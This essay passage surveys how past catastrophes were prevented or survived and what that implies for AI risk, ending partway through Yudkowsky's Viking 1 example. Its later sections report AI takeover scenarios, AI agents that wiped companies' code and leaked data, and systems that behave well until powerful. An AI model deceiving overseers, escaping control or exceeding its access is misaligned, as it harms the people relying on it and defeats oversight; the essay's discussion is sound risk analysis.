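Chatham House, a British research institute, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky. In its account, individuals prevented nuclear disaster on several occasions by using their own judgement, often in breach of their instructions. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and disagrees. He finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were nearly always careful and that most of the incidents came nowhere near war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

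Accounts of the Petrov incident disagree mainly about what would have happened otherwise. One can see Petrov as part of a system that worked, since armed forces put people in charge of warning computers to catch mistakes, or as a lucky accident. Katzenstein notes that Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, which may have made him less inclined to follow orders. Nobody can know what a more obedient officer would have done that night. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have doubted it.

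Prudence and luck can both be real. Suppose that a false alarm leads to war only if an officer passes it on, leaders believe it, and they launch their weapons before anyone finds the error. If each of these had an even chance of happening, and the chances were independent, the probability of war would be

½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

People would then handle most false alarms correctly, as Tertrais believes they did, but the chance of avoiding war through five such alarms would be only about 51%. The real probabilities may well have been much lower, but nobody knows them.

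Historians do not know how many close calls there were. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, points out that governments still keep some records secret, so a better list of known cases could give only a lower limit on the risk. But a list can also exaggerate the danger by including incidents that had almost no chance of leading to war.

Eighty years without a large nuclear war are compatible with a risk that most people would find unacceptable. Katzenstein cites an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver that the chance of such a war is about 0.35% a year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding one would be 76% over eighty years but only about 50% over two hundred. Crediting the record entirely to good management could also increase the danger. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, which includes a study of France's nuclear experience, links overconfidence to failures to learn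 from past crises. Leaders who think their predecessors were always in control may repeat risks that those predecessors regretted taking.

Deterrence and restraint probably explain why leaders have not deliberately started a nuclear war. They explain much less well why no accident has led to one, and luck probably played a substantial part in that.

### Organizations that try to avoid every error

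*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes high-reliability organizations, including American air traffic control and the navy's aircraft carriers. These organizations seek trials without errors "lest the next error be the last trial", although Wildavsky used "trial without error" to describe an absurd demand.

Some organizations prevent disasters by duplicating important equipment and checks, training constantly and encouraging people to report mistakes. Crews rehearse emergencies so that they can make their mistakes in an exercise rather than in a real emergency. Authority also depends on the situation. Officers on an aircraft carrier normally give the orders, but during a dangerous moment people defer to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

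High-reliability organizations became reliable after many disasters. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954 alone. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and the government then rebuilt its air traffic control system. These organizations therefore show how well people can prevent repeats of a disaster once they understand the danger. Morone and Woodhouse consider air traffic control a special case because controllers have nearly complete information and a limited number of things can go wrong. They think some errors are unavoidable with a new technology.

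The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the same optimism on nuclear weapons. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares it with normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed after Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Nuclear forces should be a good case for the optimists, since they have generous budgets, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

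One of Sagan's cases is the crash of an American bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. A fire broke out in the cabin, the crew bailed out, and the aircraft hit the ice about seven miles from the base there with four thermonuclear bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. To guard against false alarms, the air force kept a bomber in the area whose crew could check whether the base's early-warning radar was still there if contact with the base was lost. Sagan argued that if a bomb had exploded at the base, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

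In 1961, another bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them failed, and the last prevented an explosion. A defender of high reliability could reply that the safeguards held. If each mechanism failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all four would fail in only one of 10,000 accidents. But a crash can damage several mechanisms at once, which makes it more likely that all four fail. Katzenstein reports that the type of switch that prevented the Goldsboro explosion failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years.

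According to Katzenstein, Sagan found strong evidence for both theories but preferred normal accident theory because organizations so often resisted learning from their mistakes. Political leaders wanted weapons that would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, which Sagan thought was impossible to guarantee. Still, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016), he writes that the military had less success than people thought but "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

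### Why American technologies caused no catastrophe

Morone and Woodhouse started from a similar puzzle about civilian life. Modern technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States, even though critics had warned of one for decades and social scientists had good reasons to think that trial and error could not control these technologies. To find out why, Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect.

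Regulators had mostly let companies sell a chemical and restricted it after harm appeared. Morone and Woodhouse were surprised to find that this often worked. In the late nineteenth century, for example, beekeepers noticed that new pesticides were killing their bees. Researchers enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it and confirmed that the pesticide was the cause, and fruit growers learned to spray only after their trees had finished blossoming. Regulators could not wait for a reactor to melt down before acting, so they required strong containment buildings and wide safety margins from the start. Scientists gave the first warnings of the two threats to the atmosphere from theory.

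Morone and Woodhouse identify five strategies that together could make a system for averting catastrophe:

1. Protect against the worst outcomes, for example by containing an accident.
2. Err on the side of caution when the danger is uncertain.
3. Test for harm in advance.
4. Set priorities, since nobody can study every risk at once.
5. Learn from experience, and relax or tighten the precautions accordingly.

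The central idea is to make errors survivable first and then learn from them. This partly answers Bostrom's claim that trial and error cannot deal with existential risks, because people may be able to change a trial so that its worst error is no longer fatal, as biologists did by using weakened bacteria. But this works only for dangers that people can contain or test on a small scale, and Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that nobody could do either with the global atmosphere.

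They give regulators only part of the credit for the good record, attributing it to luck, harms that had not yet appeared and improvised solutions as well as to intelligent strategies. They do not measure how much each contributed. The Christian Science Monitor's 1987 review, "Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks", notes that they found more success than failure but describes the book as fairly limited in scope and depth.

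Morone and Woodhouse's finding that no catastrophe occurred depends a good deal on what they count. Their book covers only civilian technology in the United States, so it excludes nuclear weapons and the 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, where gas from an American company's pesticide plant killed several thousand people. Even within the United States, they accept estimates that chemicals and pollution, including workplace hazards such as asbestos, caused 4 to 10% of cancer deaths. About 460,000 Americans died of cancer each year in the mid-1980s, so these causes killed roughly 18,000 to 46,000 people a year. Morone and Woodhouse define severe threats as those that might kill thousands annually. By that standard, some of the harm they were looking for had already happened, but it was spread across many places and years.

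Some forecasters thought the greenhouse effect posed no threat of actual harm for at least half a century, and they doubted that governments would act in time because cutting emissions would be so expensive. They were right about governments, but the greenhouse effect has turned out worse than they expected. Decades of warnings from scientists were not enough to stop emissions from rising when prevention required changes to almost every part of the economy. Warming now contributes to deadly heatwaves.

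### Counting the cases

| Case | What had already happened | Was the fear justified? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early limits on CFC sprays | No detected damage from CFCs | Yes | First-time prevention, but only partial |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole over Antarctica | Yes | Unclear: repeat for the hole, first-time for severe worldwide loss |
| Smallpox eradication | Epidemics over many centuries | Yes | Repeat prevention |
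| Recombinant DNA rules | No known harm | Probably not, for the experiments restricted | Unclear |
| Atmospheric ignition | Nothing | No | Unclear as evidence of skill, since there was nothing to prevent |
| Asteroid surveys and deflection | Ancient extinction, smaller recent impacts | Yes | Unclear: an attempt at first-time prevention that no real threat has tested |
| Nuclear war since 1945 | Two cities bombed | Yes | Unclear: first-time for war between nuclear powers, with an unknown share of luck |

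The claim that people have never prevented a new kind of disaster is therefore too strong. The protection of the ozone layer is a good counterexample, even though governments would not have done enough without the discovery of the ozone hole. But it is only one case, and most of the other possible examples are inconclusive.

A list of prevented disasters probably leaves out many successes. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, observed that safety is "measured more by its absence than its presence". Investigators write reports about a bridge that collapses, but few people hear about an engineer who corrected a drawing before the bridge was built. Successful prevention can look like a waste of money, because people see what it cost but not the harm it prevented. But officials can also claim credit for stopping a disaster that would never have occurred, so a quiet year does not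 always mean that prevention worked.

A prevented disaster is easiest to recognize when the same disaster happened elsewhere. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly asked for better evidence that it was safe. The drug still had not been approved in late 1961, when doctors discovered that it caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where some doctors had given out trial samples.

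Researchers can't compare countries in this way when a danger is worldwide. Scientists could simulate what would have happened to the ozone layer if nobody had acted, because they understood the chemistry. But nobody can simulate the Cold War well enough to say how often it would have ended in nuclear war.

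## What recovered disasters can tell us about unrecoverable ones

When a city rebuilds after a war, its recovery can be evidence that people will recover from other disasters. But the war was also a failure of prevention, which is discouraging about dangers that don't allow recovery, because those have to be prevented. How discouraging it is depends on how many other threats people stopped before any harm occurred, and historians rarely count those.

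### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the different kinds of evidence fit together.

Suppose a society has faced ten serious threats. It stopped six, and the other four became catastrophes from which it recovered. For simplicity, "stopped" covers both prevention and response, the first two layers of the product formula. The society now faces an eleventh threat.

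The obvious estimate of the chance that it gets through is 4 in 10, but a record this short could easily be misleading. Statisticians often start instead from a uniform prior, which means treating every possible chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before looking at the record. The estimate then becomes

estimated chance = (times it happened + 1) / (opportunities + 2)

Prevention failed for 4 of 10 threats, so the estimated chance that it fails for the next one is 5/12, or about 42%. Recovery failed in 0 of 4 cases, which gives an estimate of 1/6, or about 17%. The second estimate is above zero because four recoveries are too few to show that recovery always works. If recovery failed one time in six, a society would recover four times in a row about 48% of the time.

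A permanent loss requires the threat to get through and recovery to fail, so its estimated chance is

5/12 × 1/6 = 5/72 ≈ 7%

Now suppose nobody could recover from the eleventh threat. The chance of failing to recover rises from 1/6 to 1, which raises the chance of permanent loss to 42%. The society had seemed fairly safe because it was good at rebuilding, although it had stopped only six of the first ten threats.

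Then historians discover 90 more threats, which the society had stopped so early that nobody recorded them. Now 4 of the 100 known threats have got through, so the estimate falls to 5/102, or about 5%, even for a threat that allows no recovery.

| Record | Next threat gets through | Recovery fails | Permanent loss if recovery is possible | Permanent loss if it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
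| 10 threats, 4 recovered catastrophes | 5/12 | 1/6 | 6.9% | 42% |
| The same, plus one more recovered catastrophe | 6/13 | 1/7 | 6.6% | 46% |
| The same 10, plus one more prevented threat | 5/13 | 1/6 | 6.4% | 38% |
| The same 10, plus 90 more prevented threats | 5/102 | 1/6 | 0.8% | 5% |

Adding one more recovered catastrophe to the list slightly lowers the estimated risk from a threat like the earlier ones, but raises it for a threat that allows no recovery. An optimist who adds another plague or war therefore weakens the case for optimism about the dangers that worry critics. But critics can't simply adopt the 42%, because it assumes that the list of threats is complete, and real lists almost certainly leave out many that people prevented.

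The estimate for recovery also depends heavily on the starting assumption, because the record contains no failed recoveries. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to chances near 0 and 100%. It lowers the estimated chance that recovery fails from 1/6 to 1/10, but lowers the chance that a threat gets through only from 42% to 41%.

### Threats that are not alike

The calculation treats all 11 threats as if they were drawn from the same pool. Real threats differ in how hard they are to stop, and this affects which of the 90 forgotten ones should count. If most of them were minor, like kitchen fires that a neighbour put out, they are weak evidence about whether the society could stop a war. If only 10 of the 90 were as serious as the original threats, the record is 4 out of 20, and the estimate is 5/22, or about 23%.

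The rule also ignores the order of events. If the four catastrophes came first and the society then stopped six threats in a row, it may have learned something. In that case the last six events are a better guide to the next threat, and using only those gives a 1/8 chance that it becomes a catastrophe. If the society stopped the first six threats and failed to stop the last four, its defences may be getting worse or the threats more dangerous, and using only the last four gives 5/6. So the same ten events can support estimates from about 13% to 83%, depending on their order and what people think changed.

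A threat may also be unlike anything in the record. With no relevant cases, the rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%. This figure only restates the uniform prior, so it is not evidence that a new technology has an even chance of causing a catastrophe.

Most new dangers only partly resemble old ones. Quarantine might still work against an engineered disease, for example, but existing vaccines might not if its makers had designed it to evade them. Using history properly means asking which defences worked in the past and whether they would still work against the new threat.

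### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the probability that prevention fails by the probability that recovery fails is correct only if the second is the probability that recovery fails after this particular threat has got past prevention. That probability is hard to estimate from past catastrophes, because whatever allows a threat to defeat prevention may also make recovery harder. For instance, an intelligent adversary could plan to defeat both.

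Suppose one threat in ten is of a kind that a society can neither stop nor recover from. The true risk from the next threat is then at least 10%, compared with the 7% in the example. Ten threats in a row would have a 35% chance of including none of this kind, so the society could have a perfect record of recovery and no warning. Any society that still exists to keep such a record must have met none of them.

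Defences can also interfere with one another, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge they do not model. Their example is travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment but might also happen to hinder terrorists. One disaster can also remove a precaution against another. In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and diverted aircraft crowded the Tenerife airport so much that planes could not use their normal taxi routes, which were separate from the runway.

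### Would people try harder if more were at stake?

Optimists can reply that people allowed some disasters to happen because they expected to survive them, and that people would surely try much harder to prevent one that might kill everyone. If so, a mediocre record of preventing recoverable disasters would exaggerate the danger from unrecoverable ones.

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that people who predict the future often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. They extend present trends because that is easier than working out how people will respond, and they confuse warnings about what will happen if nobody acts with predictions of what will happen. His examples include forecasts of environmental disaster and the Y2K problem, the risk that computer programs that stored years as two digits would fail in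 2000. He suggests that people who worry about existential risk may share this bias, although they may have thought about the subject enough to overcome it.

Readers who commented on his essay offered counterexamples. In 1914 diplomats had about a month to prevent a world war and failed. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, but many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Another reader questioned how many of the predicted disasters had been real.

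Schubert does not claim that people always act in time. He later added that they are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster under any of five conditions:

- It arrives too fast for them to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen at all, or the signs are hard to observe.
- It is visible but less pressing than their immediate concerns, as he thinks climate change is for many voters.
- Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will pay.
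- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

These conditions matter because an existential threat could meet several of them at once. The possibility of extinction gives people a strong reason to act, but they may dispute that the threat is real until the end. Even if they agree about the danger, they may still do too little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a commons risk, in which many people know that an activity does harm but continue because each gains from it.

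In the invented example, recovery reduced the chance of permanent loss from 42% to 7%. For the reply to hold, people would have to achieve the same reduction without recovery, through extra effort to stop five out of every six threats that would otherwise have got through. If they stopped only half, the risk would still be 21%.

Barnett applied the optimistic view to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He thought there were already clear signs that society would give the danger roughly the attention it deserved, citing President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. One order is a small part of society's response, so its revocation doesn't refute Barnett, but it shows that early attention may not produce lasting protection.

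Good evidence for the reply would have to come from cases chosen without regard to their outcomes. One of Schubert's readers suggested gathering a representative sample of warnings and checking how they turned out. To test the optimists' claim, researchers would also need to record how bad each threatened disaster was, how much people did about it, and what would probably have happened if they had done nothing. The claim would gain support if people had stopped a larger share of the real threats when the stakes were higher. Finding that people spent more on graver threats would not be enough, since those may also be harder to stop.

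The cases so far are mixed. American regulators demanded far stronger precautions for nuclear reactors than for most chemicals, as the optimists would expect, but governments did much less about greenhouse gases than the stakes seemed to justify. Schubert adds that an optimistic prediction could be self-defeating, because people who trust others to make a great effort may see less need to make one themselves.

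### Disasters that leave no observers

No one can look back on the extinction of their own species, so the past that people see may be unrepresentative, through a selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate catastrophic risks from Earth's history will therefore tend to underestimate them. The "shadow" is the set of catastrophes so severe and so recent that no one would be here now if they had happened.

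Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. P is the chance that it happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. They take P as 0.5 and Q as 0.1. Picture 1,000 planets like Earth:

1. The volcano erupts on 500 of them and stays quiet on the other 500.
2. People survive on only 50 of the planets with an eruption.
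3. So 550 planets still have people, and 50 of those planets, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past.

If these people took that frequency as the risk, they would put it at about 9%, when it is really 50%. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio between the true and apparent risk the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it if it does. Only about 9% of the histories that leave survivors include the catastrophe, so survivors who estimate the risk from their own past will tend to put it 5.5 times too low. This error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that history should give people no confidence at all in estimates of how likely an event is if that event would certainly kill everyone.

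The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays with far more energy than any accelerator produces have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to discuss the matter if the Earth had been destroyed.

The effect doesn't apply to most of the disasters in history books, because only a catastrophe that leaves no observers anywhere is bound to be missing from the record. When a town or a people fails to recover, outsiders can still find out. Historians know from Icelandic records and ruined farms that the Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century. Local records have gaps for other reasons, such as lost documents, but they do include failures to recover.

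Even for those catastrophes, evidence from elsewhere may help. Ćirković and colleagues say the bias is smaller when scientists study the same hazard in places where human survival was not at stake, as astronomers do when they count exploding stars in other galaxies. The Moon could in theory provide a better record of asteroid impacts than the Earth, but scientists can't yet date enough of its craters.

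The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks there is no bias to correct. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts that people could not have observed their own extinction, but argues that their beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had. On this view, humanity's long survival is itself evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare.

Thomas compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow it, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is almost no evidence for the diet. But if the researcher picked ten young people at random from those who follow it and all of them reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Thomas argues that it is easy to mistake humanity's position for that of the centenarians who were sought out.

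Thomas's main thought experiment involves Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars. If an eruption had ended life on Earth, Jill would still exist but Jack would not. Both study Earth's geological record and learn that life survived every eruption. Jill can clearly use the frequency of past eruptions to estimate the risk. Jack knows everything relevant that she knows, plus the fact that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why this should change Jack's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

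A small calculation shows how his reply works. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived, and that their chance of surviving any eruption is 10%, as before. We can compare two claims about the chance of an eruption in each period, one that it is 1/2 and the other that it is 1/11.

| | Chance of eruption is 1/2 | Chance of eruption is 1/11 | Which claim it favours |
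|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors will tend to have seen unusually few eruptions, as the second row shows, but the first row matters much more. The combined odds of 72 to 1 are the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses. Thomas compares leaving out the first row to base-rate neglect, the mistake of judging a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

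The second, more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* fits his view better than the model with one volcano. It starts from uniform priors and covers a number of possible disasters, some of which occurred, though none of those was lethal. If four of 10 possible disasters occurred, it gives the same 5/12 and 1/6 as the invented example, with no upward correction for the catastrophes nobody could have seen.

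Thomas's position depends on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers think a person should reason as if they began without knowing who they were and then learned it. On some versions of that approach, learning that you are one particular person is evidence for worlds with fewer people, and therefore for worlds with more fatal disasters, such as eruptions, because these reduce the number of people who ever live. Thomas answers that people should be able to reason about chances in the ordinary way without first settling how many people will ever exist. He expects this to be one of the controversial parts of his argument, but it seems reasonable, since almost any event could affect how many people are born.

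The choice between the two views sometimes makes little practical difference. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom considered cosmic events that could destroy whole planets, and tried to avoid the selection effect by using the date the Earth formed. If such events were frequent, observers would probably find themselves on a planet that formed earlier. According to Thomas, this method gives an average wait of at least 2.5 billion years between events, while taking the record at face value gives at least 4.5 billion.

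The view can matter more for dangers that people might set off. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and still thinks the Earth will stay habitable for at least millions of years in most plausible cases. But he argues that a natural catastrophe, such as runaway global warming, might be long overdue, so that unexpectedly small human actions could trigger it. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival gives no special reason to think the Earth is this fragile, though climate science might still give one.

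### How long humanity has survived

The estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any one year comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They didn't try to list every natural danger. Instead they asked how high the total risk could have been, given how long people have survived. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

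e^(−μt)

A high risk makes a long survival very unlikely, so the length of the record sets an upper limit.

| Record of survival | Upper limit on annual risk | Chance of surviving so long at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 10 |

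They regard the limit of 1 in 14,000 as almost certain and the other two as likely. All three are based only on humanity's survival, so they also cover natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a selection effect could have misled them. Early humans may have needed a long time to develop the ability to study their own past, and only those lucky enough to avoid extinction would have lasted that long. When they assumed this ability could arise by chance at any time, correcting for the effect raised their limits by less than a factor of two. The record became useless only when they assumed the ability was almost certain to take about 200,000 years to arise. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became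 widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks the original limits needed no correction, so he accepts them.

Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on human survival. Species in the human family typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, and the fossil record suggests at most about 1.8 extinctions per million years for a typical mammal species. Both are consistent with the limits. Ćirković and colleagues mention that the Toba eruption in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, which would have made survival a narrow escape. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this because communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

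The low rate of natural extinction is good evidence that people are fairly safe from nature, but it doesn't distinguish our ability to prevent disasters from our ability to recover from them. Our ancestors could do nothing to stop an asteroid or a supervolcano. They survived because the worst events were rare, and because they lived in many places and could endure lesser disasters.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined, and new technologies create dangers that early humans never faced. At the 1 in 10 standard, surviving eighty years with nuclear weapons rules out only an annual extinction risk from them above about 1 in 35. For a technology that has existed for ten years, the threshold is about 1 in 5. Even these weak limits depend on the risk staying constant, whereas ÓhÉigeartaigh expects further breakthroughs to make weapons more devastating and easier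 to use effectively.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the risk of extinction from man-made causes is already well above their upper limit for natural ones. They take Kennedy's lower estimate of the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. The risk of extinction in 1962 would then have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, but humanity's 200,000 years of survival cannot show that either number is too high.

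The record remains partly useful when technology makes an old danger worse. A claim that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year implies that modern conditions have increased the risk from disease at least 14-fold, or 870-fold if the strictest limit is right. People can then ask whether air travel and crowded cities could plausibly have increased it that much. They can't make this comparison for a technology with no natural counterpart.

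## Whether harm from advanced AI could be recovered from

Advanced AI has no natural counterpart, so humanity's long survival is a poor guide to whether people could recover from harm caused by AI. Recovery would depend on what AI damaged, who was left to repair the damage, and what could stop them.

Someone who is confident that an AI catastrophe will never begin can be optimistic without having a view on recovery. But an optimist who thinks one might well begin has to explain who would contain it or rebuild afterwards.

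### Four kinds of harm

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish the risk that AI might cause human extinction through misuse and accidents from the risk that AI systems might do so by pursuing goals contrary to human interests. When considering recovery, it helps to separate misuse from accidents, because a deliberate attack and a broken power grid need different repairs, and to separate a sudden loss of control over AI from one that takes decades.

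| Harm | What people might restore | Who could do it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, in which people attack others with AI | Health, public services, damaged computer systems | Survivors, and countries the attack missed | A disease that spreads everywhere; further attacks |
| Accidents in infrastructure | Power, payments, communications, lost data | Engineers, companies and governments | Many systems failing at once; too few people who can run them without AI |
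| Takeover by AI systems | Human control of governments, weapons and industry | Anyone the AI systems had not disabled or deceived | The AI systems themselves |
| Gradual loss of human control | The power and skill to make important decisions | Voters, workers and officials who still had influence | Dependence on AI; nobody left with enough influence to reverse it |

Swoboda and colleagues describe a worrying example of misuse, in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. A chemical attack would strike one place, and people elsewhere could send help, as they have after many disasters. An engineered disease is more dangerous because it could reach the helpers too. But the attackers would be human, so they would need food, money and probably accomplices, and their own disease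 might kill them.

Accidents in infrastructure are probably the easiest of the four to recover from. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI agents, systems that can act by themselves. He thinks people should expect accidents whatever precautions they take, because companies are putting unpredictable agents into networks that are already complex and tightly coupled. Agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. He and a colleague earlier sketched accidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, and he judges that even the largest would fall well below a national or global catastrophe. Many such accidents could still use up much of what a country gains from AI.

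Engineers can usually restore a failed system from backups or run it by hand for a while. Recovery becomes harder if banks, hospitals and power companies all depend on the same model and it fails everywhere at once, or if the people who knew how to work without it have retired.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for relying on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give several reasons to expect that AI, like electricity and the internet, will transform society but remain under human control.

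People adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A company can release a model overnight, but hospitals and factories have to test it, retrain their staff and reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt.

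Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual picture of superintelligence, in which machines are as far above people on a scale of intelligence as people are above other animals. They think intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale, and that the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always increased their power with tools, so AI systems should be compared with people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they think people can still keep it from gaining dangerous power, for example by auditing and monitoring it, giving each system access only to what it needs, and building in automatic shut-offs.

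They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about forecasting may not hold for long. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by 2026 language models were already better forecasters than the typical member of the public, though not better than the best human forecasters.

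Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most speculative of the dangers to be catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does disastrous harm that neither its developers nor its users intended. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They argue that an AI system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would not fail this way. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem, but think people have advantages in solving it, since they can examine the inside of the system and use other AI systems to help catch it.

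Finally, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on AI catastrophe, so governments should prefer policies that would help however AI develops. Their examples include early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few organizations, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and because a flaw in one model could do harm everywhere if everyone relied on the same few.

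Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" broadly, to cover both limiting the damage when harm occurs and making harm less likely after a shock such as the theft of a powerful model. Much of what they recommend is therefore prevention rather than recovery.

Their second essay, from May 2026, concerns only misuse. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the self-replicating programs that spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Programs that search for flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have mostly helped defenders.

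Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can also intervene at different stages of a biological attack. An attacker who had learned from AI how to make a pathogen would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could have suppliers screen synthetic DNA orders, and could track dangerous materials. Restricting AI companies would gain only a few months before freely available models caught up, and enforcing the restrictions for longer would require ever greater control over research.

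They don't expect resilience to come about by itself. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and protecting them would take new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. They say the American government is bad at this, whereas restricting a few companies may need only a presidential decision. They therefore understand why restriction tempts people worried about AI.

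This argument depends on preventing repeat attacks. It works well for cyberattacks, because the victims of past attacks survived and could improve their defences. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be the worst disaster in history, although screening DNA orders might stop even a first attack.

Neither essay settles what would happen if its authors were wrong about superintelligence. They leave military AI out of the 2025 essay, and they acknowledge that some policies they favour, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one were possible. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, which is sensible only if people would discover the mistake while they could still correct it.

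### One attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think people would discover too late that they had lost control of a superhuman AI. In their 2025 book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that anyone who builds such an AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences that threaten humanity's survival. Soares argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* that there would be no retries. The book's claim is limited to a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*.

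Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, explains the idea with three failures that had nothing to do with AI.

The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio in case something went wrong after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the mistake.

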